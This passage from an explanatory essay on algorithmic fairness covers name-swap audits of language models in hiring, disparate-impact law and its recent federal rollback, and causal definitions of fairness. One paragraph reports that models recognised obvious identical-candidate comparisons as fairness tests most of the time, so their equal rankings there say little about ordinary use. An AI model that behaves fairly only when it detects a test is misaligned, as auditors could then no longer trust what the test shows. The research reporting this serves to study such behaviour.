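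### Switching names for a language model

An auditor can submit the same application to an algorithm twice, changing only the name, without raising suspicion. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. For about 6,000 real US job postings, they built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They then asked each model to answer yes or no to a phone screen for each candidate.

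Five of the models show the range of results. A positive gap favors white names. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of pairs in which the two names got different answers.

| Model | Release | White rate minus Black rate | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points | 15.2% |
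| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 points (not significant) | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (not significant) | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 points | 2.3% |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favored white names. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favored Black names, two of them only weakly, and the other four had no significant gap. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations of models, though the earlier generation is a single model. They also say GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the gap among human employers, which they put at 1.6 points. Kline and colleagues' main estimate of the employer gap is 2.1 points, about the same as GPT-3.5-turbo's.

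GPT-5.4-mini has almost no average gap, yet swapping the name changed its answer more often than GPT-3.5-turbo's (last column). The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled. A zero average gap is therefore not enough for counterfactual fairness, which concerns individual decisions. Some of the changes may have come from particular names, regardless of the race they suggest, or from random variation in the model's output. Submitting identical applications twice would measure the random variation.

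A second audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found less evidence of differences between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They took 12 basic profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, put 40 different names on them, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The gap between Black and white names in callback decisions was 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. The two audits share only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, and used different profiles and questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

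Vohra and Ravikiran were mainly concerned with the audit itself. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any they found for race. In one part of the study, rewording the instructions appeared to bias the models against Black names by about a third of a rating point. But the Black and white names in that part were on different applications, and the effect vanished when they compared matching applications. Switching experiments provide strong evidence because they use random assignment or exact matching, and a carelessly chosen subsample can undo either.

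When four candidates had identical applications apart from their names, the models ranked all four equal every time. When asked afterward what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test in 89 percent of cases. That figure fell to 2 percent when Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the comparison by varying the candidates' quality. A tie on an obvious test is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats ordinary applicants. But the models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties don't show a hidden racial preference.

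The direction of a gap can depend on the wording of the job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied this wording and found that inclusive language led models to favor non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit disadvantaged those candidates. An audit that used only one style of posting could have found either result, depending on the style.

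### What a name conveys

A name may convey social class as well as race, so an employer who reacts to class would appear to react to race. Because family background varies even among distinctively Black names, Kline and colleagues compared first names of the same race and sex. They found no significant differences in contact rates. This is some evidence against the class explanation, but the comparison would not detect a class stereotype that employers attach equally to all distinctively Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran say that their design cannot separate class from race.

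The larger difficulty is deciding what to keep fixed. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a later chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, discusses a study in which 38 testers bargained for cars at about 150 dealerships. The researchers gave them similar clothes and rental cars and scripted answers. Black men still received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. The researchers did not try to give everyone the same accent, and the chapter defends this choice because accent is part of what people understand by race. If dealers also react to clothes or manners that they associate with Black customers, a study that makes testers dress and talk alike will underestimate the discrimination.

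For this reason, the chapter regards most such studies as tests of blindness, or whether a decision maker directly uses the protected attribute. World 2 fails such a test and World 1 passes. Someone who thinks World 1 is unfair because of how people came to finish the course will need other evidence.

### Reading the rule

An auditor who can read an algorithm's formula may be able to see whether it uses group membership without submitting test inputs. The World 2 rule has a separate cutoff for each group, and the insurer's R* contains a group term. Large language models have no short formula to read, so auditors change the models' inputs instead.

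Even when an auditor can read the formula, the absence of group membership from it is weak evidence that it treats the groups alike. Suppose the World 2 employer deletes group membership from its files but keeps addresses, and 95 percent of group 1 live north of a river while 95 percent of group 0 live south of it. The employer now hires people with middle grades only if they live in the north. It hires about 194 of the 204 middle-grade applicants in group 1 and about 10 of the 195 in group 0, so most of the double standard remains. An auditor who switched the group on an application form would see no change in the decision. Switching the address would reveal the rule, but the auditor has to think of testing the address and judge that it is not a legitimate qualification.

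Proxies are harder to list in free text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work in which nine open-weight models could detect demographic identity from the prose of résumés without names, and other work in which dialect alone changed models' decisions. An auditor who changes only the name may give the model contradictory signals about demographic identity.

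Another experiment hides the group from the decision maker. An employer could review a random half of its real applications without group information and compare the results with those for the other half. Its hires would change in World 2, where it would have to apply one cutoff to both groups, but not in World 1. *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that this design avoids fictitious people and disputes over what a name conveys, because it measures only how a change in procedure affects real applicants. Decision makers may still substitute other information for what is hidden. The chapter cites evidence that when laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records, employers used race as a stand-in.

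### Where the qualifications came from

None of these experiments can show why members of group 0 finished the course half as often. To find out, an auditor has to look at the college's fees and admissions, and at when and why the employer adopted the requirement.

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, cites a history of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* It says that the company kept its jobs rigidly segregated by race and introduced a new written test on the day that Title VII took effect. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. A switching experiment would have shown that the test treated identical answers identically. The date suggests a reason for having the test at all, although the trial court found no discriminatory intent.

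### How courts obtain the missing evidence

Outsiders rarely have access to an employer's rule, its validation studies or the history of its requirements. US disparate-impact law addresses this by letting a statistical disparity open an inquiry in which the employer must then produce its own evidence.

Under Title VII, the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups. Plaintiffs generally do this "through statistical comparisons", according to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law. The employer must then prove business necessity. If it does, the plaintiff can still respond by proposing a suitable alternative practice.

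Both employers in the hiring example hire group 0 at half the rate of group 1, so the same figures could support a complaint against either. The second step distinguishes them because the World 1 employer would present its evidence that the course predicts ability, while the World 2 employer would have to defend its test, which would be hard to do without revealing the unlawful double standard.

A disparity alone does not satisfy even the first step. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a case that relied on the different racial makeup of two sets of jobs at an Alaskan salmon cannery, and required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice responsible. The Court also left the burden of persuasion with the plaintiff throughout. Congress reversed that second ruling in 1991 by making the employer, who usually has the relevant records, prove business necessity.

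### The retreat from disparate impact since 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", told all agencies to give its enforcement low priority, and required a review of pending investigations and lawsuits. It describes the doctrine as a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. The statute allows employers a defense, but the order's underlying objection is that the threat of lawsuits makes employers balance their hiring by race.

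The Office of Legal Counsel developed that complaint in its opinion of June 9, 2026, which the Justice Department says helps to implement the order. The Office concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional, and that a disparity should lead to liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Its main example is New Haven, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The hiring example gives the complaint some basis. The World 1 employer has no better test, so its quickest way to close the gap is to treat the groups differently, which it has so far avoided.

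The opinion also changes what evidence would be disclosed. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and high school diplomas, the kinds of requirement that Duke Power lost its case over, would count as job related unless the plaintiff could show otherwise. The World 1 employer would no longer need its evidence about the course, and an employer whose course predicted nothing might not have to reveal that. Unequal cutoffs like those in World 2 would remain illegal, but a plaintiff would be less able to use the disparity to make the employer explain its rule.

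The Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact parts of its regulations for recipients of federal funds in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines on how employers should validate their tests. Final action is projected for November 2026 and the effective date for January 2027, according to a National Law Review summary of the government's regulatory agenda.

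None of this amends Title VII. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain available, and NWLC's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) argues that the opinion contradicts decades of court decisions and cannot change the law. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which makes hiring software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

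In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close, by the end of the month, every pending charge that relied only on disparate impact, with limited exceptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's annual review, reports that the agency has also eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labor economists. Workers whose charges it closed get a letter that gives them 90 days to sue in federal court, where they, rather than the agency, have to obtain the employer's rules and records.

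## Do causal definitions of fairness escape the problem?

The experiments in the previous section provide evidence missing from the original records. Causal definitions of fairness instead add assumptions about how the records arose, and compare a person's score with the score they would have had in another group.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed the best-known definition of this kind. A decision is counterfactually fair if changing a person's group, along with everything that the group influences, would leave their chance of each result the same. For someone with features x in group a, and any other group a′:

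P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a), for every y

The subscript A←a′ means that an intervention has set the group to a′. Both sides of the definition describe the same person, rather than two people who share some features.

Applying a counterfactual definition of fairness requires structural equations as well as a causal graph. These equations determine each variable's value from its direct causes and from hidden background factors, written U. The calculation has three steps: infer the person's hidden factors from what we know about that person, set the group to its new value, and recompute everything that depends on the group.

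The insurer's applicant from group −1 with a driving record of 0.5 has a 27 percent chance of being a safe driver. Suppose each person has a fixed level of caution, and the level needed to drive safely is lower in group 1, perhaps because its members have safer roads. Everyone in group −1 who drives safely would also drive safely in group 1, and so would 86 percent of those who now drive unsafely. There is therefore a 63 percent chance that this applicant's record would have been 2.5 in group 1. Even R̃, which is the driving record alone, is not counterfactually fair under these equations.

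The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only variables that group membership does not influence, including estimates of the hidden factors. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges members of that race, even without using race. If the preference for red is X = A + U, where A is race and U is aggressiveness, the insurer can recover U by subtracting A from X. Counterfactual fairness permits this direct use of group membership to cancel its influence elsewhere, which the sceptic's test for unresolved discrimination does not.

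Counterfactual fairness distinguishes between the two worlds with the job advertisement. Changing a person's sex would reverse every decision in World 3 and none in World 4, so only World 4 is counterfactually fair.

Counterfactual fairness does not separate the insurer from the lender. Nothing influences A in either of their graphs, so if everyone in group −1 had belonged to group 1, their scores would have had the distribution that group 1's scores have now. A counterfactually fair score must therefore satisfy demographic parity here, and neither R* nor R̃ does in either scenario. To be counterfactually fair, the lender would have to accept equal shares of the two groups. Lending to the richer half of each, for example, would require a wealth cutoff of about 1.84 in group 1, where the chance of repayment is 97.5 percent, and −1.84 in group −1, where it is 2.5 percent.

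### Fairness along chosen paths

Path-specific fairness is a more flexible version that forbids the group's influence only along certain paths. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) define it formally in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. One first chooses a set of unfair paths from group to decision, then recomputes each person's decision using a different group along those paths and the person's actual group along all others. The rule is fair if this recomputation leaves the average decision unchanged among people with the same relevant features.

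For the insurer and the lender, we can split the average effect of changing A from −1 to 1 into two parts:

| Score | Through the group term | Through driving record or wealth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's R* | +2 | +1.52 | +3.52 |
| Lender's R* | 0 | +3.52 | +3.52 |
| Insurer's R̃ | 0 | +1.52 | +1.52 |
| Lender's R̃ | −2 | +3.52 | +1.52 |

The totals are the differences between the groups' average scores, so they have to match across the scenarios, but the parts need not. If we forbid only the path through the group term, the lender's R* and the insurer's R̃ pass and the other two scores fail, a result no oblivious criterion could give.

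But causal definitions can distinguish the two situations only after someone has drawn a different graph for each. As Hardt and colleagues pointed out, a dataset containing the group marker, driving record and wealth fits both graphs equally well. An auditor who mistakenly gave the insurer the lender's graph would approve the profiling score and reject the driving record.

### Three algorithms, three graphs

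Some analysts try to infer the causal graph from the data with causal discovery algorithms. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three of them on UCI Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. The PC algorithm removes links between variables that are independent once others are held fixed, and assumes that there are no hidden common causes. FCI works similarly but allows for them. GES adds and removes arrows to improve a measure of how well the graph fits the data.

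PC found a direct arrow from sex to salary, and indirect paths through marital status, working hours and other variables. GES produced a much sparser graph. It also had the direct arrow from sex, but no directed path from race to salary. FCI left most of the relationships unresolved. Among race, sex, age and marital status, only marital status had a path to salary on which FCI could determine the direction of every step. No path from any of these four attributes to salary appeared in all three results.

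Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because FCI assumes less than PC and should leave more causal relationships undetermined. Zanna and colleagues do not treat the three graphs as equally credible. They worry that an analyst who ran only GES might report that race does not affect salary, when the result shows only that GES found no path from race to salary among the recorded variables. The dataset does not record inherited wealth or discrimination by employers.

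One proposal is to attach a "Causal Card" to every causal claim about fairness. The card lists the exact claim, the graphs considered, the assumptions and omissions that matter, and whether the finding holds under plausible alternatives. It also labels the claim stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and records what the institution did in response. For the insurer and the lender, a card based only on the shared file would have to label the claim unresolved. Nobody has yet tested whether auditors would use such cards well, and an analyst can list only the omissions they think of.

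### One graph, one dataset, two answers

Even if experts agree on the correct graph, counterfactual fairness can still be unidentifiable. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) shows this with two models of salaries at a startup.

Let A be 0 for women and 1 for men, W an employee's performance and S their salary, both on an arbitrary scale. The personal factors U_W and U_S are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Both models have arrows from sex to performance, from performance to salary, and from sex directly to salary. The salary equation is S = A + W + U_S in both, so men get one point more than women who perform equally well. Only the performance equation differs:

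- Model 1: W = −A + U_W for everyone
- Model 2: W = U_W for women, and W = −1 − U_W for men

A bell curve centered on zero looks the same when reversed, so men's performance has the same distribution in both models. The joint distribution of sex, performance and salary is therefore the same.

A woman with a performance of 1 and a U_S of 0 earns 1. In Model 1, she would have had a performance of 0 as a man, and the bonus for men would have brought her salary back to 1. The same cancellation happens for everybody, so sex makes no difference to anyone's salary and the salaries are counterfactually fair. In Model 2, sex changes nearly everyone's salary. The same woman would have had a performance of −2 as a man and a salary of −1, while a woman with a performance of −1 would have earned two points more as a man.

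Even an experiment that assigned sex at random could not distinguish the models, because we would still observe only one of each person's two possible salaries. Plečko and Bareinboim prove a more general result. If the group influences the result through some other variable, data and a correct graph do not determine the effect on an individual, or the average effect among people with the same features, even without hidden common causes. Stronger assumptions can make it possible to determine these effects. One is monotonicity, the assumption that a change of group never raises the result for some people and lowers it for others.

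### Effects that the data do determine

Averages over broader groups are easier. With the correct graph and no hidden common causes of the kind that would interfere, Plečko and Bareinboim show that one can compute the total, direct and indirect effects for the whole population, for the members of one group, and for people who share a characteristic such as age that the protected attribute does not influence. The direct effect on salaries, for example, is

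Σ_w [E(S | A = 1, W = w) − E(S | A = 0, W = w)] × P(W = w | A = 0)

E means "average". The formula compares men and women at each level of performance and weights the differences by how common each level is among women. (For a continuous variable, the sum becomes an integral.) The formula gives +1 in both models. The indirect effect, through performance, is −1, and the total effect is zero.

For this, an analyst only needs to sort the features into those the group influences and those it does not, because the arrows within each set do not affect the results.

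Plečko and Bareinboim also use the example to criticize counterfactual fairness. In Model 1, the salaries satisfy the definition even though the company pays men more for equal work and women perform better. Ricardo Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed the definition, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that it was meant for building predictors, not for diagnosing salaries that a company has already set. He adds that anyone who thinks pay should depend on performance can choose a path-specific version that allows it. This is a fair defense of the definition as a design rule, but it implies that an auditor of existing decisions should look at the direct effect separately.

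### Reporting a range

When the data do not determine an effect, they may still limit it to a range of values. Reporting that range instead of a single number is called partial identification.

In the hiring example, the employer hires 60 percent of group 1 and 30 percent of group 0. If group membership and hiring have no common causes, the employer would have hired 60 percent of all applicants had they all belonged to group 1 from birth, and 30 percent had they all belonged to group 0. If everyone who would be hired as a member of group 0 would also be hired as a member of group 1, group membership changes the outcome for 30 percent of applicants. If no one would be hired in both cases, it changes the outcome for 90 percent. The records therefore rule out a share of zero, but they cannot narrow the range of 30 to 90 percent any further.

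Real graphs have more variables and hidden causes, so *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) samples thousands of models that fit the data and the graph. It calculates the effect in each model and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. In a test on 50,000 simulated records, the ranges contained the true values.

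They then applied the method to COMPAS. They reduced every variable to two values, such as whether the score was above 5, and built the graph from FCI's output and background knowledge. The effects below are percentage-point changes in the chance of a high score. An effect "through common causes" is a difference that arises because something else, such as a person's neighborhood, is related to both the attribute and the score.

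| Change | Effect | 95 percent range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other races to African-American | Through common causes | +23.5 to +27.7 | 4 |
| Under 30 to over 30 | Direct | −23.5 to +0.1 | 24 |
| Female to male | Through criminal record and charge | −5.8 to +17.4 | 23 |
| Female to male | Through common causes | −12.8 to +15.2 | 28 |

The range for race is narrow because the graph has no path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by construction, and common causes have to account for the entire gap between the groups, which is 25.4 points in the raw data. The result is in effect an ordinary comparison of two groups with a margin of error.

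By the same construction, COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race. But Rho and colleagues introduce their approach with a graph in which race influences a defendant's prior record, because judges may be stricter with some defendants. Adding that arrow could change the conclusion, so a Causal Card would have to classify this claim as assumption-sensitive. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that their findings depend on the graph. They also argue that the effect through common causes should count as unfair, since an algorithm that receives or estimates a defendant's zip code may discriminate against African-Americans.

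Some of the wide ranges are still informative. For a woman charged with a misdemeanor who has at most two prior charges, being a man would have raised the chance of a high score by 8 to 47 percentage points. For a woman charged with a felony who has more than two, it would have lowered the chance by 2 to 41 percentage points. Plečko and Bareinboim proved that effects at this level of detail are unidentifiable, but here the method at least finds their direction. However, the ranges leave out the most extreme 5 percent of the sampled models, even though the data do not exclude them, and which models count as extreme depends partly on how the computer draws them.

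### Allowing for hidden common causes

The formula for the direct effect on salaries assumed that nothing hidden influences both performance and pay. Sensitivity analysis measures how strong such a hidden influence would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

Suppose some employees have a senior manager's support, which improves their performance and salary. Support is equally common among men and women, and nobody records it. Let one standard deviation of support add b points to performance and c points to salary. A man who performs as well as a woman is further above the average for his sex, so he probably has more support. Comparing men and women with equal performance therefore overstates the direct effect of sex, by exactly bc in a linear model. The true effect is 1 − bc, which is 0.75 if b and c are both 0.5.

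For the effect to vanish, b × c has to equal 1. This is possible only if support explains at least half of the variation in performance within each sex. If support affected performance less, it would have to affect pay so strongly that salaries would vary more than they do. An auditor who finds it implausible that support explains so much of performance can conclude that the company pays men more for equal work, without knowing how much support anyone received.

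Researchers have developed more general versions of this calculation for fairness. Zanna and colleagues cite Fawkes and colleagues (2024), who found that conclusions about causal fairness can be sensitive to assumptions about hidden common causes. They also cite a related method by Schröder and colleagues (2024). These methods show which assumption matters most, but someone still has to judge how strong a hidden cause could plausibly be.

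### What the criteria force a college to do

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even when the causal model is completely known. They imagine a college whose admissions committee sees only each applicant's race and test score. Race influences educational opportunities, which influence both preparation for college and the test score. They prove that counterfactual fairness requires the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of race or score.

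The proof starts with the applicants who have the highest chance of admission, say white applicants with a score of 1,500. Counterfactual fairness requires their chance to equal the average chance of the Black applicants they might have been, who could have had any score. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it equals the maximum, so every Black applicant must have the highest chance too. The same reasoning, starting from Black applicants, shows that every white applicant must also have it.

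If the committee also knew applicants' ages, and race had no influence on age, it could admit people by age but still not by score. This result depends on uncertainty about what score each person would have had if their race were different. If a change of race moved every score by exactly 50 points, the college could set cutoffs 50 points apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unrealistic.

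In their example, path-specific fairness leads to the same lottery if it forbids only the path through opportunities and test scores. But the lender and the insurer still get sensible rules if it forbids only the direct use of the group, through the group term. The lender must then decide on wealth alone and the insurer on the driving record alone. The severity of the constraint therefore depends on which path it forbids, and forbidding an influence on a person's qualifications can make those qualifications unusable.

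A second theorem covers several causal criteria, including path-specific fairness. For almost every distribution, if a policy satisfies one of these criteria, everyone in a broad class of decision makers would prefer some alternative. In the college example, these are people who want more graduates and either favor diversity or are neutral about it. In simulations with 100,000 hypothetical applicants, the policy satisfying each criterion produced fewer graduates and admitted fewer students from the disadvantaged group than some alternative.

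Someone who regards fairness as a right can reply that respecting rights often means accepting worse outcomes, and that the theorem is only about consequences. That reply is harder to defend for a lottery that ignores all preparation, especially one that leaves the disadvantaged group with fewer places. Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the theorem is not a reason to return to observational criteria.

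Silva discusses a related worry about lending. A business owner who faces prejudice from local customers has a higher risk of default. A counterfactually fair score does not lower that risk, so approving the loan may leave the owner in debt. He suggests that society share the cost of failure, for instance through public funds or tax incentives for banks. That would make the loan less dangerous for the borrower, but a lender cannot adopt this policy alone.

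### Is it only demographic parity?

Counterfactual fairness would be an observational criterion if it were equivalent to demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that it nearly is. They claim that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial change. On several datasets, two simple methods that equalize the distribution of predictions across groups did better than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness.

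Silva accepts the first claim only when nothing influences both the group and the score. Otherwise, a score could use a cause of the group. Changing a person's race does not change their mother's race, so a score that used the mother's race could be counterfactually fair and still differ greatly between races. Kusner and colleagues had noted this possibility and advised treating the mother's race as protected too.

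He rejects the second claim altogether. His counterexample is a score that measures how many standard deviations each person is above or below their group's average. Its distribution is the same in every group, so demographic parity holds. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between a person's result and the one they would have had in the other group. If the correlation is 1, everyone keeps their relative position and the score is fair. If it is 0.5, a woman one standard deviation above the average for women would be expected, as a man, to be only half a standard deviation above the average for men. The two salary models are the extreme cases, with correlations of 1 and −1 between an employee's performance as a woman and as a man.

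According to Silva, the proof of the second claim fails because it treats a mathematically constructed hidden variable as a real cause. World 3 also refutes the equivalence, since it satisfies demographic parity but is not counterfactually fair.

Rosenblatt and Witter are nevertheless nearly right about what can be tested. In the special case, a score that violates demographic parity cannot be counterfactually fair under any model. If a score satisfies demographic parity, some model that fits the data makes it counterfactually fair, because one can always pair people across the two groups who have equal scores. We can therefore use the data to test for demographic parity, but not for any further requirement of counterfactual fairness.

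### Can anyone switch race or sex?

All of these definitions treat the group as a variable that an intervention could change. In 2020, Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that race and sex are not such variables. In their view, many of the features that a causal graph shows as effects of sex, such as expectations about suitable work, are part of what sex is as a social category. Similarly, being unmarried is part of what makes a man a bachelor by definition, not a cause of it, so nobody could change one while holding the other fixed. If sex is related to some features in this way, a causal graph should not have an arrow from sex to those features, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if sex changed and they did not.

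A milder form of the objection is that the counterfactual question has too many answers. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone who applies counterfactual fairness must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and decide what makes one close to ours. For example, a Black applicant imagined as white might have the same parental income and street address, or both might be different.

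Silva dismisses the general argument as an "old favorite zombie". Race has many aspects, and perhaps no single intervention could change them all, but this does not imply that none of them can be a cause. That seems right, though the analyst must then say which aspect the variable A stands for.

Nilforoshan and colleagues describe a common response: studying how decision makers perceive race, for example by changing the name on an application. The intervention is then clear, but it captures only what happens after the decision maker sees the name. This method can find the insurer's group term without settling what race or sex is. It cannot show how much wealth the lender's applicants would have had if they had been born into the other group.
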